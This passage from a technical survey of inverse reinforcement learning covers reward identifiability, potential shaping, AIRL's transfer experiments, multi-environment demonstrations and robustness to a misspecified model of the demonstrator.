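According to Theorem 5.2 in Fu and colleagues, a reward r'(s, a, s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state s. This cannot be right as stated, because potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a disentangled state-only reward therefore gives another disentangled reward that depends on s'. The recomputed column in the table is an example. So are the small world's own rewards, which are given on arrival and so depend on the next state, not the current one. The theorem also conflicts with the paper's own summary of the shaping result, which Cao and colleagues also cite as holding in every environment.

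The published proof covers less than the theorem. From a state S, action a leads to A and action b to B, and both states lead back to S. The agent gains 1 for leaving A and loses 1 for leaving B, so it should choose a. Fu and colleagues shape this reward and store it by state and action, which moves the +1 to action a at S and the −1 to action b. If a instead leads to B and b to A, a learner trained on the stored reward still chooses a, and loses 1 under the original reward each time it returns to S.

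This example proves that one particular reward stored by state and action fails. The shaping potential is 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B. If the learner recomputes the shaping from the actions' new destinations, it gets −1 for a and +1 for b, so it correctly chooses b.

A narrower version of the theorem holds when the true reward depends only on the state and the learned reward has one number per state and action. In an environment where actions don't affect what happens next, the agent is indifferent between them under the true reward. A disentangled reward must also leave it indifferent, so it has to give every action in a state the same number. If the learned reward can also depend on the next state, it can be a state-only reward plus any shaping, by the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell.

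In AIRL, the important restriction is that g depends only on the state. If g meets this restriction and is correct, the whole of f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) transfers in theory, so the user does not have to discard h. If g can also depend on the action, it can encode the old policy's preferences, and recomputing h will not remove them.

### AIRL's transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested the restriction in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions. The reward was 1 for any action in one of the states and 0 in all others. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant, while AIRL with an unrestricted g recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the optimal policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward performed optimally, but the policy for the unrestricted one did only slightly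 better than choosing actions at random.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 does not cover these environments because they were random, but Cao and colleagues' condition helps to explain the result. Comparing three actions with a fourth in each of 16 states gives 48 equations for 16 unknowns. When the probabilities are drawn independently, these equations almost always have only constant solutions.

The larger tests used continuous movement. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going left around a wall during training and right around it during the test. The second used the disabled ant. In both, the researchers learned a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy on it in the altered one. The scores below are averages over five runs. "Whole-episode method" is the earlier proposal by Chelsea Finn and colleagues.

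| Source of the test policy | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trained on the whole-episode method's state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trained on the whole-episode method's state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

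In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the state-action reward, the new policy tried to follow the old path, which was now blocked, and did slightly worse than GAIL's old policy. The state-only reward was less successful with the ant, where the policy trained on it scored 41% as much as one trained on the true reward. But that policy learned a new way of moving. The original ant ran sideways, while the disabled one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs.

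A state-only form was not enough by itself, since the whole-episode method, already weak at imitation, failed with and without it. AIRL also differed from the other methods in using a linear function for g in these tasks, while their discriminators were two-layer neural networks. A simpler reward may generalise better, but this cannot explain the gap between the two versions of AIRL, since both used a linear g.

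Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on behaviour from the current iteration and the previous 20, to avoid learning a reward that suits only the latest policy.

### Later attempts to reproduce the transfer

Several later papers reported poor transfer from AIRL. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Many of the failed attempts had replaced AIRL's original algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated both of Fu and colleagues' continuous transfers and added three more, two into a more complicated maze and one to an ant with legs twice as long.

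Rewards that AIRL learned with PPO transferred well when SAC trained the new policy, with results close to those of SAC with the true reward in all five transfers. When PPO also trained the new policy, the results were notably good only in the original maze transfer. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Rewards saved at six points late in training all worked, so the successes did not depend on a lucky stopping point.

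In the retraining test by Diwan and colleagues, the policies that PPO trained with AIRL's reward for the ant scored only 0.10, although the environment had not changed. Given the results above, PPO may have caused some of this failure, but it cannot have caused all of it, because it scored 0.63 on the same task with TRIRL's reward.

It is less clear why SAC should spoil the learned reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the reward that depends on the policy and therefore on the old dynamics. But the derivation assumes that the learner has an entropy bonus and the demonstrator does not. Theorem 5.1 avoids this term by assuming that both are soft-optimal. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou report the same five transfers but attribute the problem to the noisier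 updates that come from reusing old data. An algorithm that reuses old data without an entropy bonus could help distinguish the two explanations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its training signal faded before it had learned to imitate the demonstrator.

The transfer method also has a problem. Under the theory, the new learner should receive g, but the algorithm printed in Zhang, Zhou and Zhou gives it the whole training signal, f − log π. The shaping in f is harmless, but if π is the old policy, the −log π term rewards the new learner for actions that the old policy avoided.

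### What the restriction costs

A state-only reward cannot favor one action over another if both lead to the same state. Suppose the demonstrator in the small world could reach A on foot or by taxi, and usually walked to save money. Under any state-only reward, a soft-optimal agent would walk and take the taxi equally often, so no such reward could explain the demonstrations.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a general test. A state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when one set of state values satisfies an equation for every pair of actions in every state. The equation requires λ times the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities to equal the discounted difference in the expected value of the next state. Most environments have many more equations than state values, so an arbitrary policy will usually fail the test. When it does, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares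 fit, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, restricting g reduced the imitation score most clearly on Half-Cheetah, where the score halved. It fell by 12% on Ant and by only 2% on Swimmer. The standard version of Half-Cheetah penalizes the robot for the force it applies, which a function of the state cannot represent, but the experiments do not show how much of the loss this explains. The random policy's score on Half-Cheetah appears as 988.4 in one rendering of the paper and as −988.4 in another. The negative number is more plausible, because random movements incur the force penalty and seldom carry the robot forwards. If it is correct, the robot still learned a good deal from the restricted reward.

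One way to keep the action in the reward is to choose the potential by some other rule. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bases it on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future, and presents the resulting state-action reward as transferable. This fixes the potential, but empowerment need not match the demonstrator's values. In the small world, A and B offer one action each, so the agent has no influence in either and their empowerment is equal, although their values are 10 and 0. The reward for actions at S would then have to account for the whole preference for going left, and after the swap the learner would still go left and earn 3.

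## How much do demonstrations from several environments help?

Assuming a state-only reward, a known payoff or a particular potential makes up for information missing from the demonstrations. Another option is to watch the demonstrator pursue the same goal in a second environment, which helps make the reward independent of the dynamics. A new learner in the original environment doesn't need this, because soft-optimal demonstrations from that environment already give a reward that is policy-independent in the outcome sense.

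### Two environments and one reward

Suppose the payments in the small world belong to the actions, so that "right" pays 3 and "go" at A pays 10 wherever they lead. At temperature 1, the logarithm of the odds of going left equals the difference in total reward between the two routes. In the original world this is 7, so the observer knows only that

(r_left − r_right) + (r_A − r_B) = 7,

where r_A and r_B are the payments for "go" at A and B. Now let the demonstrator act in a world where left leads to B and right leads to A. Going right earns 13 there and going left earns 0, so the log-odds of going left are −13:

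(r_left − r_right) − (r_A − r_B) = −13.

Adding the two equations gives r_left − r_right = −3, so going right gives 3 more immediate reward than going left. Subtracting them gives r_A − r_B = 10, so "go" gives 10 more reward at A than at B. Only the overall levels of the rewards at S and of the rewards for "go" remain unknown to the observer, and no choice in either world depends on them.

Adding a demonstrator with a different discount factor also determines r_A − r_B. In the original world, a demonstrator that discounts the second step by a factor of 0.2 values going left at 2 and going right at 3, so its log-odds are −1. The patient demonstrator's log-odds are 7. The difference of 8 must equal 0.8 · (r_A − r_B), so r_A − r_B is again 10.

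Cao and colleagues prove the general result for discounted problems that never end. Each demonstrator's policy determines the reward except for one unknown value per state. If both demonstrators have the same reward, the two expressions for it must agree for every state and action:

λ log π_1(a|s) + v_1(s) − γ_1 E_1[v_1(s')] = λ log π_2(a|s) + v_2(s) − γ_2 E_2[v_2(s')].

With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values v_1 and v_2. The observer must know both discount factors and both sets of dynamics. At best, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward.

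Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ_1 P_1a and I − γ_2 P_2a side by side, where P_1a and P_2a contain that action's transition probabilities in the two environments, and they stack the resulting blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, because the equations then leave only one degree of freedom.

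Rolland and colleagues show that if two demonstrators differ only in their discount factor, the condition for identifying the reward reduces to the one Cao and colleagues gave for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator. So when one demonstrator is enough to identify a state-only reward, adding a second with a different discount factor makes it possible to identify the reward without assuming it is state-only.

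The rank condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. The condition also held in a grid of 100 cells when the two environments differed only in the probability that a move went astray, which was 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other.

### Transfer when the reward stays ambiguous

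Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many environments the observer uses. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot affect. A demonstrator who enjoys rain then behaves exactly like one who is indifferent to it. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and prove that the reward can never be identified up to a constant when the state includes one.

This ambiguity does no harm in a new environment where the agent still cannot affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular third environment. Every reward that fits the first two demonstrators produces the optimal policy in the third environment if and only if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further.

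The unknown reward levels in the small world can make transfer fail. Adding 20 to both rewards at S and subtracting 20 from both rewards for "go" changes no behaviour in either of the two worlds. But suppose that in a third world, going left ends the episode at once, while going right still leads to B. The true totals are 0 for left and 3 for right, but the altered rewards make them 20 and 3, so a learner using those rewards would go left.

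Rolland and colleagues tested the weaker condition in a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The reward is not identifiable there because the wind direction is part of the state. The demonstrators came from environments that differed in how often each wind blew, and after four environments, adding more gave no new information. The reward recovered at that point still differed from the true reward, but it gave the optimal policy under a new distribution of winds.

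They also studied an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. Two environments gave a rank of 552, but identification required 799. The reward was still good enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the demonstrations determined it exactly, including the constant.

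A reward that has to work in a wider range of environments must be identified up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier result that, for rewards with one number per state and action, identification up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to any full-dimensional set of dynamics. A set is full-dimensional if it contains some transition law together with every sufficiently small change to it. This result is consistent with the wind experiment, because a full-dimensional set would include environments where the agent has some influence on the wind. Demonstrations from only one environment cannot guarantee exact transfer even to all slightly different environments, unless the observer restricts the form of the reward.

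### A reward that fits twice and fails the third time

These results assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant. Estimated dynamics cause a similar problem, since a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far it is from losing rank, to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error.

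Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which a completely wrong reward nearly passes. The example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and a temperature of 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The candidate reward is the negative of the true one, so it penalizes state 1.

In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. The demonstrator's choices have no effect, so it picks each action half the time. It would do the same under the negative reward, and its loss under that reward is zero.

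In the second environment, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.25, except that one of the actions in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. If β is 0.1, a soft-optimal demonstrator takes that action 47.6% of the time, compared with 52.4% under the negative reward. The demonstrator's loss under the negative reward is about 0.013, and an observer would need roughly 1,200 visits to state 0 to distinguish the two rewards with 95% reliability. The rank condition still holds for every β above zero.

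In the third environment, the agent can never leave state 1. From state 0, one action leads to state 1 and the other stays put. With the true reward, the soft-optimal agent leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. A learner trained on the negative reward leaves with probability 0.04. Its discounted return, including entropy bonuses, is 11.39 when 16.20 is possible, a loss of 4.81. (The formula printed for this environment puts the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of only 1.14. The published figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

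### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain the failure geometrically. Each reward is a point in a space with one axis for every combination of state and action. Demonstrations from one environment locate the true reward only up to shaping, and with two states the shaped versions form a plane. The second environment gives another plane. Adding a constant is a form of shaping in both environments, so the two planes meet along a line of rewards that differ only by a constant. An observer who knows both planes exactly can place the true reward on that line, and so knows it up to a constant.

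With a finite number of demonstrations, the set of rewards that fit each environment is known only to within some margin of error. If the sets for two environments meet at a large angle, their margins overlap only near the intersection. If the angle is small, the margins overlap much farther out, and a reward far from the true one can fit the demonstrations from both environments.

Principal angles extend this picture to any number of states. The first principal angle between two environments is the smallest angle between a direction in one set of shaping changes and a direction in the other. It is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already used, and so on. This second angle is how far the book is open, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the example with β = 0.1, it is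 only about 3.8 degrees.

The example also shows that two very different environments may not be informative together. The usual probability of moving to state 0 is 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other, but this difference is the same for every action, so it reveals almost nothing about what the demonstrator wants. An informative second environment has to change what the demonstrator can achieve by choosing one action over another.

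Theorem 3.10 turns the angle into a guarantee. Suppose both demonstrators have a loss of at most ε̂ under the learned reward, and let θ_2 be the second principal angle between their environments. Then in every environment with the same states and actions,

learner's loss ≤ ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ_2/2)).

The proof applies Lemma 3.6, which relates losses to distances between rewards, in each environment, then uses trigonometry to bound how far the learned reward can be from the true one, apart from a constant. The bound for transfer to every other environment is 1/sin²(θ_2/2) times the bound for a new learner in the demonstrator's own environment. This factor is 2 when θ_2 is 90 degrees but about 900 when it is 3.8 degrees.

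In the two-state world used earlier to illustrate that bound, an angle of 3.8 degrees would raise the factor between the two losses from about 6 × 10^17 to about 5 × 10^20. So in practice, the theorem is useful for comparing pairs of environments but not for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. With more than two demonstrators, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the pair with the largest second angle, which may waste much of the information from the other demonstrators. They also expect similar guarantees to be difficult to prove without an entropy bonus, unless the observer restricts the reward in some other way.

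Theorem 3.11 covers a reward learned from a single demonstrator. It uses the largest principal angle, θ_max, between the old environment and the new one:

learner's loss ≤ (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) }.

Here D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the braces but not the second, which depends only on how much the environment has changed. If the dynamics change only slightly, all the principal angles are small and the reward still works approximately. But with the worst-case constants, the change must be very small for the bound to guarantee a small loss. In the same two-state world, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an angle of less than 0.15 degrees, even with unlimited demonstrations.

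Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the second angle in a windy grid of 36 cells. The wind direction was fixed within each environment, unlike in the test by Rolland and colleagues. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an equally strong east wind. Stronger winds made the angle between their environments larger. The true reward gave +1 or −1 to ten randomly chosen state-action pairs. The researchers then used the learned reward to train new policies in a strong south wind, and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before.

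In both new environments, the learned reward worked better when the demonstrators had faced stronger winds, and the effect was larger in the grid with reassigned actions. But the method needed many demonstrations, and the tests used 1,000 to a million from each demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest reducing the number needed by restricting the reward to fewer parameters.

### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

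If demonstrations are expensive but the environment is easy to change, the observer can choose the environment for the next demonstration. For example, changing an object's weight costs a robotics laboratory much less than paying a skilled operator. Villin and colleagues study this choice for a fixed list of environments and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

One method measures how much the soft-optimal policy in each environment would change if the reward changed in a given direction. A few demonstrations in an environment reveal much about that direction if the policy there would change a lot, but no number of them will help if it would not change at all, as with potential shaping. After each demonstration, the method searches for the environment that would reveal the most about the directions that remain most uncertain, and uses it for the next demonstration.

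These calculations use the current estimate of the reward, which may be badly wrong at first, so the method begins with a warm-up phase that cycles through all the environments. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this phase, the worst loss in any environment on the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for N demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of reward parameters that the environments can identify together, not on the number of environments. If the method instead kept cycling through the list for all the demonstrations, the bound from their analysis would grow with the number of environments.

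In an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term, which depends on how much the best policy there relies on aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments can reveal. This term is a bias that more demonstrations from the listed environments cannot reduce, so the observer has to add a different kind of environment.

Villin and colleagues ran their first experiments on lists of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In the "uniformly diverse" lists, rewards learned in any one environment transferred poorly to all the others. In the "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some environments resembled each other and others were isolated. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the table gives its worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

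| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method without guarantees | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
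| RIME, one policy imitating demonstrators from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

On the uniformly diverse lists, using several environments reduces the loss far more than actively choosing among them. Cycling through environments cuts the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active choice lowers it only to 2.86. On the other lists, cycling wastes demonstrations on environments that provide much the same information. Active choice reduces the loss there by a further third, and concentrates on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transfer well to many others.

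With demonstrations from only one environment, a policy copied by behavioural cloning did better in the worst new environment than policies trained on a reward inferred by IRL, on both kinds of list. The inferred reward transferred better than the copied policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although rewards are expected to transfer better than policies.

The theory does not fully explain the advantage of active choice. The bound for active choice improves on the bound for cycling only if there are more environments than identifiable reward parameters, and these lists of ten environments were too short. The warm-up also made the results slightly worse, although the proof depends on it. Nobody can compute the required warm-up length in advance, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations. They suspect that a shorter warm-up than their analysis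 requires would be enough.

In a second test, the list contained 100 random mazes with up to three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding. If a human demonstrator got frustrated and sat down in a corner instead, the method would infer something false about the rewards.

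All these environments had known dynamics and were small enough to solve exactly. For each new demonstration, the algorithm must also find an optimal policy for every environment it has used, which would take a lot of computation in larger problems.

### Moving a reward to one known environment

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the case where the observer has demonstrations from only one environment and knows where the new learner will act. They resolve the ambiguity in the reward by assumption, as economists do, for example by fixing the reward of giving no treatment in a medical problem. They then study how estimation errors carry over to the new environment.

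The obvious method first estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then plans with it in the new environment. The first stage never solves its equations perfectly, and the remaining error is carried into planning as part of the reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that, to a first approximation, this removes the error's direct effect on the new environment's values, although errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

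They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. The new environment had different dynamics, a different discount factor and a different temperature. With 2,500 demonstration episodes and the lowest temperature, the joint method reduced the average squared error in the new environment's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so most of the improvement in the values did not lead to better decisions.

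A variant of the joint method had almost the same loss, although the squared error in its reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-stage method. A more accurate reward therefore does not necessarily produce a better policy in a particular environment. The joint method's reward is also less independent, and so less reusable, because its estimate depends on data from the new environment. It has to be estimated again for each further environment, while the two-stage method can reuse the reward it already has.

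### Choosing among the rewards that remain

If no further demonstrations are available, the observer has to act despite the ambiguity. Most methods pick one reward that fits the demonstrations and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that this does not show how badly the resulting policy might perform.

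In the small world where payments belong to the actions, an observer who has watched only the original version must choose a policy for the version where left leads to B and right leads to A. From the demonstrations, the observer knows that (r_left − r_right) + (r_A − r_B) = 7. If it also knows that the payments at S lie between 0 and 5 and those for "go" between 0 and 10, then r_A − r_B can be anything from 2 to 10, and going right in the new version is worth between 3 less and 13 more than going left. An observer who picks an arbitrary reward from this range might go left and earn 13 less than it would by going right.

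The learner could instead choose the policy that does best on average over all the rewards that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by the same two authors, points out that this requires planning only with the average of those rewards, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward. If all values of r_A − r_B from 2 to 10 are equally likely, the average is 6. Going right is then worth 5 more on average, so the learner always goes right.

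The result depends on how the observer weights the rewards. The paper shows that giving equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others to be demonstrated. It therefore constructs weights that make all policies equally likely, and derives a formula for the average reward that an algorithm can estimate from demonstrations alone.

In their robustness paper, Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy whose worst loss over all the fitting rewards is smallest. In the example, that policy goes right with probability 13/16. Its loss is 2.44 whether r_A − r_B is 10 or 2, whereas always going right could have a loss of 3. This rule is more cautious than averaging, but the policy is hard to compute in general. The paper's algorithm only estimates how much better one given policy is than another, which is a simpler task. If the observer wants a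 single robust reward instead of a policy, the best choice may not even fit the demonstrations.

The smallest achievable worst-case loss, 2.44 here, also measures how much the missing information matters for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli call it the "uninformativeness" of the evidence. If the observer also knew that the payments at S were at most 3, r_A − r_B would have to be at least 4. Going right would then be better under every reward that fits, and the uninformativeness would be zero, even though r_A − r_B could still be anything from 4 to 10.

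## What happens when the demonstrator is not optimal in the way the method assumes?

To infer which rewards fit the demonstrations, an observer needs a model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. The most common models assume that the demonstrator is strictly optimal, soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Like a soft-optimal demonstrator, a Boltzmann-rational one chooses better actions exponentially more often, but it judges each action by its ordinary optimal Q-value, which leaves out future entropy bonuses. People match none of these models exactly. For instance, behavioural scientists have found that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than by a constant factor per step, and that they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Skalse and Abate therefore study how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

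### Which mistakes are harmless?

Let f be the assumed model of the demonstrator, which maps each reward to a policy, and let g be the demonstrator's actual mapping. If the true reward is r*, an observer with unlimited data sees the policy g(r*) and infers some reward r_H for which f(r_H) = g(r*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if, for every r*, every such r_H has the same optimal policies as r*. A stricter version requires r_H to rank all policies in the same order as r*. Both versions also require the inferred reward to meet the same standard when the demonstrator does follow f, and f must be able to produce every policy that g can.

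| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | wrong temperature |

The strict model is fragile because a single lapse counts as evidence that the wrong action is as good as the right one. The Boltzmann model allows for many kinds of lapse, but not for a soft-optimal demonstrator, who may take a worse action more often than a better one. Suppose that stopping gives a reward of 1, while entering a room leads to ten exits that each give 0. A soft-optimal demonstrator values having options, so at temperature 1 the soft value of the room is log 10, or about 2.3, and the demonstrator enters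 79% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality concludes that entering is worth 1.3 more than stopping, and a learner that maximises the inferred reward enters and gets 0.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

The table is for an observer who knows the discount factor and the dynamics. Under all three models, an error in either, however small, can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a three-state environment, where an agent can go directly from the start to the end or detour through a midpoint.

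Suppose the direct step gives a reward of 1 and both steps of the detour give 0. The demonstrator is soft-optimal at temperature 1 with a discount factor of 0.90, so it goes directly 73% of the time. The observer wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89. It correctly infers that the direct route is worth 1 more than the detour, but more than one reward gives this difference at 0.89:

| | True reward | Another reward that fits |
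|---|---|---|
| Start to end | 1 | 1 |
| Start to midpoint | 0 | −178 |
| Midpoint to end | 0 | 200 |
| Value of the detour at 0.89 | 0 | −178 + 0.89 · 200 = 0 |
| Value of the detour at 0.90 | 0 | −178 + 0.90 · 200 = 2 |

A new learner that uses the second reward with the correct discount factor takes the detour and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1. The two rewards differ by potential shaping for a discount factor of 0.89, with a potential of −200 at the midpoint. At 0.90 the shaping terms no longer cancel, leaving a surplus of 0.01 · 200 = 2. If the observer's error in the discount factor were only 0.001, a potential of −2,000 would have the same effect.

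When the observer assumes the wrong dynamics, the problem comes from redistributing reward between next states. In an example from Skalse and Abate, the demonstrator receives a reward of 1 for moving right on a grid where nobody slips, but the observer believes that 1% of steps to the right end up on a diagonal. A reward of −1 for a straight step to the right and 199 for a diagonal one has the correct average under the observer's belief, since 0.99 · (−1) + 0.01 · 199 = 1. A learner with this reward avoids moving right on the real grid, where every such step is straight and earns −1.

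Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart two rewards are after removing shaping, redistribution and differences of scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that no method based on these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error in the dynamics. The same holds for any error in the discount factor, provided actions affect where the agent goes.

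A learned reward causes problems when someone uses it without the assumptions behind it. A learner that plans with a discount factor of 0.89 and the same entropy bonus behaves exactly like the demonstrator, because the observer chose the reward to fit that behaviour under those assumptions. Anyone who shares a learned reward should therefore also share the discount factor and dynamics model used to infer it.

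The demonstrator's log-policy avoids this problem. Its formula contains neither a discount factor nor the dynamics, and in the demonstrator's real environment it ranks all policies as the true reward does, whatever the observer believes. An observer who always chose it would be right there, but would have learned nothing beyond behavioural cloning. Skalse and Abate's definition still does not count this observer as robust, because the method, judged at a discount factor of 0.90, would also have to give the right answer for a demonstrator who really does use 0.89. Skalse and Abate prove that, under their definition, no rule for choosing among the rewards that fit can make a model robust when it otherwise would not be.

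Restricting the possible rewards can help. If the observer knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 changes the comparison between the two routes by at most 0.1, too little to reverse it. Skalse and Abate point out that rewards with one number per state and action cannot differ by redistribution alone, and that rewards given for only a single transition cannot differ by shaping. Such restrictions work only if the true reward satisfies them, and even then they do not guarantee robustness.

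### Can the observer learn the demonstrator's mistakes as well?

An obvious remedy is to infer the behavioural model from the demonstrations along with the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot support this. Call the demonstrator's way of turning rewards into actions its planner. Many combinations of planner and reward produce the same policy. If the demonstrator in the small world always goes left, for example, these combinations all fit:

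| Planner | Reward | What a competent new learner does with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | the true reward | goes left and earns 10 |
| Minimises return | the true reward times −1 | goes right and earns 3 |
| Follows the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for every step | may do anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the demonstrator would take, 0 for the rest | goes left and earns 10 |

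Demonstrations from more environments can resolve the ambiguities caused by reward shaping, but they cannot distinguish the first two rows, because minimising the negative of a reward is the same as maximising the reward in every environment.

Simplicity provides almost no evidence against some very bad combinations of planner and reward, if it is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination. Any planner and reward that together produce the policy also describe it, so the shortest program for the policy is at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any combination that fits. Turning the policy's program into the third or fourth row takes only a few more lines, so those rows are about as simple as an explanation can be. Turning the first row into the second takes little more than two minus signs. The true combination may be much more complicated,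 since a realistic planner has to include all of a person's biases. The argument does not prove that simplicity always favours a false combination.

One approach is to make assumptions about the demonstrator's biases. Every IRL method that fixes a model such as soft-optimality already does this, which rules out planners that minimise return or ignore the reward. Researchers have also modelled demonstrators who discount hyperbolically or avoid risk. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but these errors shrink as the model improves. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data, separately from the reward, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

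Another option is to collect a different kind of data. Borja Ibarz and colleagues, for example, combined demonstrations of Atari games with people's stated preferences. If the demonstrator in the small world says it would rather end at TA than at TB, the rewards in the second and third rows look wrong. But answering is also behaviour, and this conclusion assumes that the demonstrator answers in line with its reward. An assumption about honest answers may still be easier to defend than one about skilful planning.

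### When the error stays in proportion

Other results suggest that an imperfect demonstrator does limited harm. Villin and colleagues consider a demonstrator who is soft-optimal in every environment, but for a reward slightly different from the true one, such as a person who is a little mistaken about the goal. They prove that the learner's loss is at most a constant times the sum of the usual estimation error and the demonstrator's own worst loss. More demonstrations reduce only the estimation error. The constant on the demonstrator's loss in their proof is about 16.

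Assuming the wrong temperature is a special case that only rescales the reward. The demonstrator's loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in the inverse temperature, so doubling a small error quadruples the bound. Skalse and Abate treat this mistake as harmless because rescaling a reward does not change how it ranks policies. Villin and colleagues count it as a loss because their learner keeps the assumed entropy bonus, so it acts too randomly or not randomly enough.

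Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for an imperfect demonstrator likewise worsens only in proportion to the demonstrator's error. These findings are compatible with the negative ones because a small mistake by the observer always leaves an almost correct reward among those that fit. Suppose the demonstrator's real discount factor is γ and the observer assumes γ'. If V is the demonstrator's true soft value, the following reward explains the behaviour perfectly under the wrong assumption:

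r(s, a) + (γ − γ') · E[V(s')].

When V lies between −10 and 10 and the discount factor is off by 0.01, this reward differs from the true one by at most 0.1. In the three-state example the two are equal, because the demonstrator has nothing left to gain at the midpoint. But −178 and 200 fit just as well. Skalse and Abate require every reward that fits to be acceptable. Villin and colleagues instead limit the size of the reward and keep sampling noise from moving their estimate in directions that the demonstrations do not constrain. They also assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the number of steps, which rules out the errors that Skalse and Abate find most harmful.

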